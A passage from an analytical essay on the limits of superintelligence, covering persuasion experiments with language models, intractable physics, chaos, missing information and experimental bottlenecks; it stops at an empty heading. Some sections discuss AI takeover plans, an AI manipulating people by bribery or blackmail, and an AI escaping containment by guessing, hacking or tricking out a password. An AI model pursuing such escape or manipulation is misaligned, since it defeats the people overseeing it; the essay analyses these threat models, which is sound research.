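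The aircraft case is also a warning, because the same force would have destroyed a real plane. Many of the collected cases exploit a mistake in a simulation or in a scoring rule. A superintelligence that searched a simulated cell for useful effects would find errors in the simulation along with facts about cells, and it would need experiments on real cells to tell them apart. Thompson's circuit used real physical effects because he tested every design on a real chip. The collection also contains only surprises, so it doesn't show how often such searches find nothing.

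People have also put an unexpected effect in computer hardware to powerful use. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change data it had no permission to access by reading a neighbouring row of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession, which made charge leak from one row to the next. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and within a year researchers at Google had used the effect to take control of a computer. Chip makers had known that neighbouring cells disturb each other, but they had not expected an attacker to be able to do so much with it.

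In all of these searches, trials were cheap and feedback was fast. Thompson's algorithm tested 250,000 designs in two weeks, at about five seconds each. If each test had been a week-long experiment on living tissue, the same search would have taken 4,800 years. Many experiments can run side by side, but that requires more tissue and equipment.

A superintelligence would not have to search blindly if it understood the domain. An engineer who knew exactly how current leaks between a chip's cells might have designed something like Thompson's circuit in a few attempts. But people lack that kind of understanding in biology and psychology.

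Thompson's circuit is also a poor model for the fourth premise. When he loaded the design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took a hundred more generations to restore its performance. The circuit also worked properly only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. Two human brains differ far more than two parts of a chip, so a trick that a system found by trial on one person might well fail on the next. The system would have to find something that people have in common or repeat part of the search for each new person.

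### Poor data and overlooked data

A sceptic can object that people often fail to understand a domain because they have poor data about it, and that a machine starting from the same data would be just as ignorant. For example, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. A superintelligence that learned psychology from journals would read many false or greatly exaggerated results.

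A superintelligence might still be able to tell which published findings to distrust. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues let psychologists bet on 41 replications of psychology studies before the results were in. The market prices correctly predicted 71 per cent of the outcomes. So the published record contains clues about which findings are wrong, and a superintelligence should be able to find more of them, though identifying a false finding would not show what is true instead.

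The objection also fails wherever the data are good and people have missed something in them. Doctors have examined the back of the living eye since Hermann von Helmholtz invented the ophthalmoscope in 1851, but they did not know that it shows a person's sex. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported training a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which 97 per cent of the time.

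This is a very clear example of the third premise, since the regularity was real, unknown and present in ordinary medical images. It is a much weaker example of the second, because doctors have easier ways to learn a patient's sex. Predicting who would have a heart attack or stroke within five years is more useful, and the network did that about as well as a standard risk score.

Humans can be ignorant of a domain because nobody has made the right observations, or because nobody has made good use of them. Greater intelligence helps directly only with the second problem, so the strength of a claim that a superintelligence could exploit the cell or the mind depends partly on which kind of ignorance the claim relies on.

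### Contingent facts and emergent phenomena

Nielsen argues that even a mind with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power could not work out what the human body is like. It might deduce that molecules such as DNA are possible, but not that people are built from them. That fact depends on history, so someone has to observe it. The same is true of much of climate science, astrophysics and psychology.

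By contrast, thought alone can reveal an emergent phenomenon such as public-key cryptography, which needs only the arithmetic of remainders. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly chooses 6 and sends Bob the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. Bob secretly chooses 15 and sends her the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. Both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23, so they share a secret number without having sent it.

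An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 can find the secret by trying every power. If a 600-digit prime replaces 23, no published method would let an ordinary computer finish in a reasonable time. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this scheme in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), but Carl Friedrich Gauss had set out the arithmetic in 1801. Getting from the arithmetic to the scheme required no new observations, so a better mind could have found it at any point in those 175 years, though it would have had little use for it without computers.

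Most interesting cases combine the two. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one and would think the idea of fire absurd. But burning magnesium is hot enough to strip oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a strong spark and a little extra oxygen could set the deserts alight. An inhabitant who understood the chemistry could foresee this without lighting anything, but would first have to know that the sand was magnesium. A written record of one earlier examination of the sand would be enough.

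If people have already recorded a contingent fact, a superintelligence can therefore reason from it without a new experiment, just as it can from a law of nature. It cannot do this when the fact is missing from the record, which is common in biology. Nielsen notes, for example, that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it, and no physical theory contains that information.

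An accurate theory can also be too hard to use. Quantum mechanics describes water molecules very well, yet as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived from it even the standard equations for how water flows. Proteins present a similar difficulty. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins without planet-sized computers, and notes that they went quiet after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did it in 2020. He is right that the critics were too confident, but AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring, rather than working the shapes out from physics alone.

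Human psychology does not fit neatly into this scheme. How brains respond to words is a contingent fact of evolution and culture, so no one could deduce it from physics. But in letters, novels, court transcripts and billions of online arguments, people have recorded far more about one another than about the inside of a cell, and language models learn from much of that record. If a mind that mostly reads can make progress in any poorly understood domain, persuasion should be a good candidate, and researchers can also measure it.

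### How well language models persuade

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared a control group with the participants a model had tried to persuade.

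Typical conversations moved opinions by around ten points, 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The most effective combination of methods moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the possible causes:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion |
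|---|---|
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | up to 51% more |
| Instructions on which strategy to use | up to 27% more |
| Ten times more computing in training | about 1.6 points more |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | less than 1 point more |

The most effective instruction was to give the person as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Strategies taken from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than a plain request to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the experiment. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate.

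In a companion study of real elections, *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters before the 2024 American election. It moved them 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, where the candidates were less familiar, models moved opposing voters by about ten points. In this study too, models were much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

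These results count somewhat against the idea that there are powerful, easily found ways to influence the mind that humans don't know about. Neither study found anything like the cold air from Yudkowsky's air conditioner, which would surprise people who didn't know the physics behind it even if they had built the machine themselves. Political campaigners would love to shift opponents by ten points in ten minutes, but they already know that arguments and evidence can change minds. The models' advantage was that they could produce a relevant fact for nearly any objection, immediately and without tiring.

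The *Science* experiments included a small search like Thompson's. The researchers used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to recognise persuasive replies and choose among several candidates at each turn. This raised persuasion by about 2.3 points on average, and it made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an ordinary version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. So search with real human feedback can find improvements that a model's makers did not build in, but this search found no large improvement.

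### Could a superintelligence persuade much better?

Extrapolating from model size gives weak grounds for reassurance. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.6 points, raising the effect from 10 points to 50 would take 10²⁵ times as much compute. But size was a minor influence in the data. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released within a year of each other differed by about 3.5 points, while a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 on this trend. A superintelligence would differ from today's models in how it thinks as well as in size, and nobody has measured how much that would add.

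*Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) compared single messages from 24 models in an earlier experiment with 25,982 people. The larger models did better mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently, which the best ones already did almost perfectly. This suggests there is little room to make a short message to a stranger more persuasive. The result is weaker evidence about long conversations, in which a persuader can find out what the other person cares about.

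The LessWrong text *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect less room to improve on humans in persuasion than in mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people to have children, whereas proving theorems has not, so evolution should have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion. The author partly doubts this conclusion because language models already argue quite well. Evolution should also have made people good at resisting persuasion, since those who believed every stranger would have done badly.

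But people evolved to resist human persuaders, and that resistance might fail against a new kind, just as immune systems that cope well with familiar germs can fail badly against new ones. A chatbot can talk to someone every day for years, remember everything and never lose its temper. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* judges that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, but it recommends more research on long-term influence from AI companions. Ten-minute experiments cannot settle that question. They also measure what people report believing, which is easier to change than whether they will break the law or hand over a password.

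A system could learn about these stronger effects by trying them, and a widely used chatbot could run far more trials than any psychologist. Thompson needed 250,000 trials, and a popular chatbot has more conversations than that in an hour. But its feedback is poor, because it seldom gets data on what users do afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and traced part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on these easily collected ratings had picked up a real regularity in human behaviour, that people respond well to flattery, but this was already well known.

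Even if argument had only a limited power to persuade people, an AI could still have great influence over them by other means. AI Frontiers lists payment and blackmail among the means that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use. It also cites Truth Terminal, an X account run by a language model, which came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to hire a server. Bribery often works even though people understand very well how it influences them.

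A manipulator may also need only one accomplice. If each person approached has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 agrees is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Succeeding this way requires no more understanding of the mind than a patient swindler has. On average, though, 495 of the 500 would refuse, and any of them could report the attempt.

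## Limits set by computation, chaos and missing information

A swindler who approaches 500 people does not need to know in advance which ones will say yes. Bolder plans need much more foresight, and people sometimes assume a superintelligence's foresight would be almost unlimited. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) connects this assumption with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. It would see the future as clearly as the past.

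No real mind could match the one Laplace imagined. Some calculations are too long, some measurements can never be precise enough, and some facts are missing from the available evidence. These limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. But a superintelligence could still be far ahead of us without coming close to Laplace's imagined mind, so the limits matter only when a feat would require breaking one of them.

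### The equation for many electrons

In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons, which in principle determines nearly everything about chemistry and ordinary materials. The physicist titotal, who answered the claim about the falling apple, works in the field devoted to solving this equation and has explained why knowing it is not enough.

Suppose a physicist represents a small box as a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each place it might be. Because electrons repel one another, describing two takes a number for every pair of places, or a million numbers. Describing N electrons with K points in each direction takes K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing those electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers,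 more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists can cut the total to about 10⁶² because electrons are interchangeable, but that is still far too many numbers to work with.

Such a problem is intractable, meaning it is solvable in principle but needs more computation than anyone could ever supply. titotal thinks quantum computers may eventually help. About 280 error-free quantum bits could hold the state of salt's electrons on this grid, though finding the right state might still be hard.

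In the meantime, most physicists use density functional theory. It replaces the full description with the electron density at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. The theory would be exact if physicists knew the exchange–correlation functional, a formula for calculating from the density how much electrons lower their energy by staying apart. Nobody knows it, so physicists use approximations.

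titotal's test case is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and often gives half the real gap or less. A more accurate method, GW, allows for the way electrons screen one another's charge. The time a calculation takes grows as N³ with LDA and as N⁴ with GW. If 100 electrons take one minute with LDA, and the two methods differ only in this power, the times are as follows:

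| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In practice GW is at an even greater disadvantage. In *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing time as a fast density-functional calculation, based on timings for a crystal with only two atoms in its repeating unit. Even the best version of GW that titotal describes gets the gap of diamond wrong by 8 per cent and that of zinc oxide by 11 per cent. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee 1 per cent accuracy for an arbitrary material, and adds that people who expect a superintelligence to find a better method should ask how they could know that one exists.

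The N⁴ scaling applies to one method, and another method might need less computation. There is stronger evidence about the problem itself. In 2009 the physicists Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to calculate the exact functional for every possible system would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe even quantum computers cannot solve quickly. A superintelligence almost certainly couldn't find such a method, because it probably doesn't exist. However, the proof relies on electrons in specially designed magnetic fields, and few people need to know the energy of such systems.

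### Hard problems with easy cases

A proof that a problem is hard usually concerns its worst cases, and the cases people care about may be much easier. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known method takes impossibly long on some lists. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest of more than 10³⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible routes through 85,900 points on a computer chip, and proved that it was the shortest.

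Protein folding once looked just as hopeless. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has about 5×10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Computer scientists later proved that even simplified versions of the problem are as hard as the travelling salesman problem in the worst case. Yet real proteins fold in seconds or less. Evolution has mostly kept chains that fold quickly and reliably, because the others would have been useless, so living things contain few of the worst cases.

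In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next-best entrant's error was nearly three times as large.

AlphaFold's shortcut was to learn from structures that laboratories had already measured. John Kendrew and colleagues worked out the first protein structure, that of myoglobin, from X-ray measurements in 1958. The public Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A superintelligence in 1971 might have thought of the same shortcut, but it would have had only seven structures to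 learn from. It would have had to work out much more from physics or wait for laboratories to measure more structures.

### Learned approximations for electrons

When titotal wrote about band gaps in 2023, one reader replied that AlphaFold had already refuted the argument by succeeding on a problem that also involved an equation nobody could solve. titotal answered that problems in different fields need not be equally difficult, and that machine learning seemed unlikely to have similar success with electrons. Some of titotal's colleagues dismissed that possibility entirely.

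They were too pessimistic. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers built by training a neural network. On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, its average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best conventional functional tested. Skala's computation grows as N³, while that conventional type's grows as N⁴. Chemists usually want errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, Skala's error is 0.92 if the 17 of 200 molecules with the most awkward electronic structure are excluded, and 1.23 otherwise.

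The researchers trained Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had calculated with slower, more accurate methods. This is an important difference from AlphaFold, because an AI system with enough computers could produce more data of this kind without a laboratory. Luise and colleagues found that Skala improved as they added more varied examples. With the full set, it came to satisfy a physical rule about electrons' kinetic energy that nobody had built into it.

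Skala was trained only on molecules and single atoms, so crystals are a good test of whether it generalizes. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) reports band gaps calculated with Skala for 15 materials, using their measured crystal structures. The average error was 0.43 electronvolts, compared with 1.41 for LDA and 0.44 for a popular method that needs more computation. But when Skala was used to calculate the spacing between atoms in ten solids, the result was too small every time.

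A second approach keeps the fast calculation and trains a network to predict its error. Carvalho and colleagues trained one on materials whose band gaps experimenters had measured. On a benchmark of 132 materials, it cut a fast method's error from 1.13 electronvolts to 0.41, or to 0.48 for materials not used in training. GW's error on the same benchmark is 0.28, but it takes at least a thousand times as much computation. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, instead trained a network to imitate a simplified version of GW for sheets a few atoms thick. After the ordinary density-functional calculation, the network takes about three seconds on one machine with graphics processors, while the full calculation takes 42 minutes on 256 conventional processors. The network's average error of 0.029 electronvolts is measured against the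 calculation it imitates, so any mistakes in that calculation remain.

None of these methods comes close to 1 per cent accuracy for every material, so titotal's claim about accuracy still stands. The claim about computation is now weaker, because researchers can get much of the benefit of a slow method with little more computing time than a fast one needs.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on the task. An engineer looking for solar-cell materials might want a band gap between 1.0 and 1.5 electronvolts. Of 73 materials whose gaps are in that range, the corrected calculations of Carvalho and colleagues placed 31 there. Such calculations are far too unreliable for choosing a single material to build a factory around, but they could save a great deal of work for someone who has thousands of candidates and can make and measure the few dozen most promising.

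Competition also rarely requires an exact answer. Nobody has calculated perfect play from the starting position in chess, but Stockfish beats every human because it only has to approximate perfect play better than they do.

### Chaos and the value of better measurements

Even a mind with unlimited computing power would have trouble with chaotic systems, in which small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ, after a time t it has grown to roughly δe^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after a time

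T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurements. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Errors double every 0.69/λ, so the gain is about ten doubling times, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

Heninger illustrates this with pinball. Suppose the ball travels 10 centimetres between round bumpers, and the radii of ball and bumper add up to 5 centimetres. A ball that arrives slightly to one side bounces off at a slightly different angle, and by the next bumper it is about five times as far off course. If someone knows the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2.5 centimetres, enough to hit or miss a bumper, after about six bounces. If they know it to within the width of an atom, it takes about twelve.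 Quantum mechanics makes the position of an 80-gram ball uncertain by at least about 10⁻¹⁷ metres over a tenth of a second, so even perfect instruments could not extend the forecast much past 22 bounces.

Whether chaos matters for a plan depends on how long small errors take to become large compared with the length of the plan. The planets move chaotically, but errors in their predicted positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so this chaos doesn't matter for planning a mission to Mars. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

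### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is chaotic on a scale that affects people's plans. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than assuming the usual weather for the time of year. Meteorologists have long put the ultimate limit at about two weeks. By one estimate, starting data ten times as accurate as today's would give useful forecasts about 15 days ahead outside the tropics.

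Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and worked backwards through the model to find changes to the starting conditions that would improve the forecast. Repeating this many times reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

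The researchers used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so these were not ordinary forecasts. They showed that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from the right starting point. Their changes to the recorded conditions were about as large as the usual errors in weather data, so the true conditions could plausibly have differed that much from the recorded ones. But nobody has yet found such a starting point without knowing the later weather. Beyond 14 days, chaos made the necessary adjustments so fine that the researchers had to store every number with twice as many digits.

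Some of the improvement also came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which helped about as much. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if both models' forecasts improved. That brought the two models' gains much closer together, so those changes are more likely to be corrections to the weather data.

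It now seems possible that large weather systems are predictable for longer than two weeks, and a superintelligence might get closer to the limit by making better use of existing observations. But its forecast range would still grow only logarithmically with the accuracy of the starting conditions. In the GraphCast weather model, small errors double about once a day. At that rate, each extra ten days of forecast would need starting conditions about a thousand times as accurate.

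### Plans that do not need a forecast

Chaos prevents detailed prediction, but averages often remain predictable. For example, past records show how much rain London usually gets in a year, but nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages can be predicted in simple chaotic systems, and think a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, they say, even the averages can shift unpredictably.

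Readers of their essay objected that intelligence consists largely of acting, not predicting. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, holds it still and aims, rather than calculating twenty bounces ahead. People deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. A superintelligence that understood chaos would presumably avoid plans that depended on forecasting chaotic systems.

Chaos can help someone who can steer, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. In the early 1980s NASA wanted to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft already in space, to a comet, but ISEE-3 had little fuel left. Flight controllers used small, carefully timed burns and five passes by the Moon to send it away from Earth, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

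Steering requires repeatedly measuring the system and correcting errors before they grow too large to fix. The NASA controllers could do this because they had radio contact throughout. A plan that releases something into the atmosphere to act weeks later, without any signals, can't be corrected along the way. Other people can also steer the system, and they may have better access to its controls.

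Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos might also protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain sometimes behave chaotically, so parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable even in principle, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. That seems right about controlling someone's every move, but chaos offers much less protection against ordinary manipulation. Con artists succeed without predicting anyone's exact thoughts, and they adjust to what their victims say.

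### Facts that are not in the data

Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would not give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon because, as titotal notes, the gap also depends on the lump's impurities, temperature and pressure, which somebody has to measure. Differences in these conditions may be one reason published measurements disagree. Carvalho and colleagues found that when several laboratories had measured the same material, their results typically varied by about 0.10 electronvolts, which is nearly 5 per cent of the median gap in the data, 2.2 electronvolts. It would therefore be hard to confirm from published measurements that a calculated gap was accurate to within 1 per cent.

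titotal's main example of missing information is a password. An employee of an AI company chats with an AI system for a week, and has also chosen the password, of up to ten characters, that keeps the system off the internet. Could it work out the password from the chat log alone and get it right on the first try, if it had a month to think?

titotal estimates that there are about 10¹⁴ possible passwords, which is right for ten lower-case letters. With capitals and digits there are about 8×10¹⁷. The system can do much better than chance if the employee chose a memorable word, because it can learn from leaked lists which passwords people like and from the chat which languages the employee speaks. Its best strategy is to work out how likely each password is, given everything in the log, and to guess the likeliest. More thought can bring it closer to that best guess but cannot make the best guess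 any more likely to be right. If a computer picked ten characters at random, the chance is about one in 8×10¹⁷ for any mind whatsoever.

titotal counts the brains that could have produced the chat to show how hard it would be to learn more from it. If a brain is 100 billion switches and the system is unsure about only 1 per cent of them, 2 to the power of a billion possibilities remain. Like Levinthal's count, this one proves little, because nobody predicts people by going through every possible brain. titotal agrees that the system could probably guess the employee's age, native language and education.

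A better example, also from titotal, is a password based on the name of the employee's first cat, which was named by its previous owner before the employee's parents adopted it. A week of conversation may contain no information about that stranger's taste in names. No calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data contains about something else, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

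One reader replied that this example depends mostly on the words "using my chatlog alone". A real system could look for a flaw in the lock's software, or trick the employee into typing the password somewhere else. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them, even though the codes were mathematically sound. If the system could choose its target, it could also look for someone careless. When hackers stole 32 million passwords from the company RockYou in 2009, about 290,000 of them were "123456".

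titotal accepted that hacking would be the smarter approach, but objected to the way such arguments often go. Someone proposes an impossible plan, a critic shows that it is impossible, and the proposer answers that a superintelligence would think of something else. That answer can rescue any claim at all. Here, though, the reader named particular alternatives that people have already used, so the objection has less force.

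People can also mistake hidden information for missing information. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that fall apart when unrolled. X-ray scans seemed to show no writing, because the ink is also mostly carbon. In 2023 a student, Luke Farritor, trained a neural network on a faint crackled texture that another enthusiast had noticed in the scans, and it detected the Greek word for "purple" in a scroll that was still rolled up. If the ink had left no trace in the scans, no amount of intelligence could have read the word from them.

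### When there is no shortcut

Even a mind with all the facts and a perfect theory sometimes cannot predict the outcome. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step.

His best-known candidate, Rule 30, is a row of black and white squares that produces a new row at each step. A square in the new row is black if exactly one of two things is true of the row above: the square to the upper left is black, or at least one of the squares directly above and to the upper right is black. Starting from a single black square, the rule produces a middle column that looks random. To find the colour of the billionth square in that column, people run the rule for a billion steps, even though the starting row is known exactly and there is no measurement error to grow.

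Irreducibility is hard to prove. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth square in that column takes at least about n steps, so even his favourite example lacked a proof at that time. A process that looks irreducible might have a shortcut that people have not noticed, as protein folding did.

Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features that someone can predict without running the whole process. In this view, science consists of finding such pockets, and words name the useful ones. A human language has perhaps 30,000 common words, while a larger mind might work with millions of concepts and so predict far more of the world than human science can. Like us, it would still have to run some processes to the end to learn their outcomes.

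### Which feats the limits rule out

A limit rules out a feat only if the feat, exactly as described, depends on the missing calculation, precision or fact. A small change in the description can make all the difference:

| Feat | Obstacle | Could a superintelligence do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a random ten-character password first time from a chat log | Missing information | No, except by luck |
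| Get past the lock by any available means | Depends on the lock and the people | Possibly |
| Predict thirty bounces of an untouched pinball | Chaos | No |
| Keep the ball in play | Speed and skill | Yes |
| Write out the full quantum state of salt's 28 electrons on an ordinary computer | Computation | No |
| Calculate any material's band gap to within 1 per cent | Computation, and impurities in real samples | Unknown |
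| Find a better solar-cell material with the help of a laboratory | None of these limits | Probably |

The results in the table that firmly rule something out all concern exact answers to narrowly defined tasks. Worst-case hardness, irreducibility and chaos in the brain would prevent any mind from knowing everything about materials, the future or other people, but they do not by themselves rule out any particular invention or strategy.

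These limits are a serious obstacle to plans that must work the first time. A planner might design a molecular machine from approximate calculations, use it to build a second machine, and send that one out into an unpredictable world. Each stage would add new errors, with no chance to correct them. This is why titotal thinks it more than 99 per cent likely that at least one step of Yudkowsky's best-known takeover plan is intractable without extensive trials. Trials would let the planner replace uncertain calculations with measurements and correct unexpected errors, but they would require laboratories and time, and other people might notice.

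## How far thinking can replace experiments

How much a superintelligence could achieve in a year depends partly on how long it would have to wait for laboratory results. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei treats this as an economic problem. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a research programme with plenty of intelligence may likewise be limited by a shortage of something else. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but they think the delay would be much smaller than most people expect.

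### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits, such as the rules for clinical trials, also impose limits. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

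Amodei's list overlaps with the intellectual, resource and experimental barriers that Nielsen describes. Mathematical proofs that are easy to check but hard to find illustrate the intellectual barrier. Nielsen's example of the resource barrier is the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists predicted in 1964. Physicists found it only in 2012, with an accelerator that cost several billion dollars.

Physicists narrowed the search for the Higgs boson by reasoning from existing data. The theory did not specify its mass, but they combined earlier measurements of other particles to estimate it at about 94 gigaelectronvolts, give or take 25 to 30. The actual figure is 125. They still needed the accelerator to show that the particle existed. Nielsen adds that clever detector design probably made the discovery cheaper.

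Amodei expects intelligence to help most with the tools of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, many could have come years earlier, and the successful projects were often small.

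His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Better thinking could have removed only part of that delay. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In the early 2000s the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared about 4,500 of the stretches between the repeats with public databases. Only 88 matched anything, but the matches were mostly to viruses and other invaders of bacteria, which suggested that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Mojica made this discovery by thinking about existing data, but biologists had not yet read most of those sequences in 1987. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group then found another essential part of the system by experiment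 and reported it in 2011. A year later, she and Jennifer Doudna showed how to program the system.

The polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, is a better example. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983, but Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described the principle in 1971 and hardly anyone had pursued it.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, though both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. He finds the second less likely because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a discovery needs ten such experiments and each takes six months, it will take five years however many geniuses work on it.

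In a later interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei said that intelligence has diminishing returns. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, because somebody still has to try things and get medicines past the regulators. But he also said that an AI that did not have to care about people might go to Mars and build automated factories there. Some of his limits, such as the rules on clinical trials, therefore apply only to a superintelligence that respects them, though ignoring those rules wouldn't make cells grow faster.

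Amodei also bases his estimates on a system less capable than a superintelligence. He describes millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A mind that greatly outperformed Nobel Prize winners might need fewer experiments, though each would take just as long.

### The shopping trip

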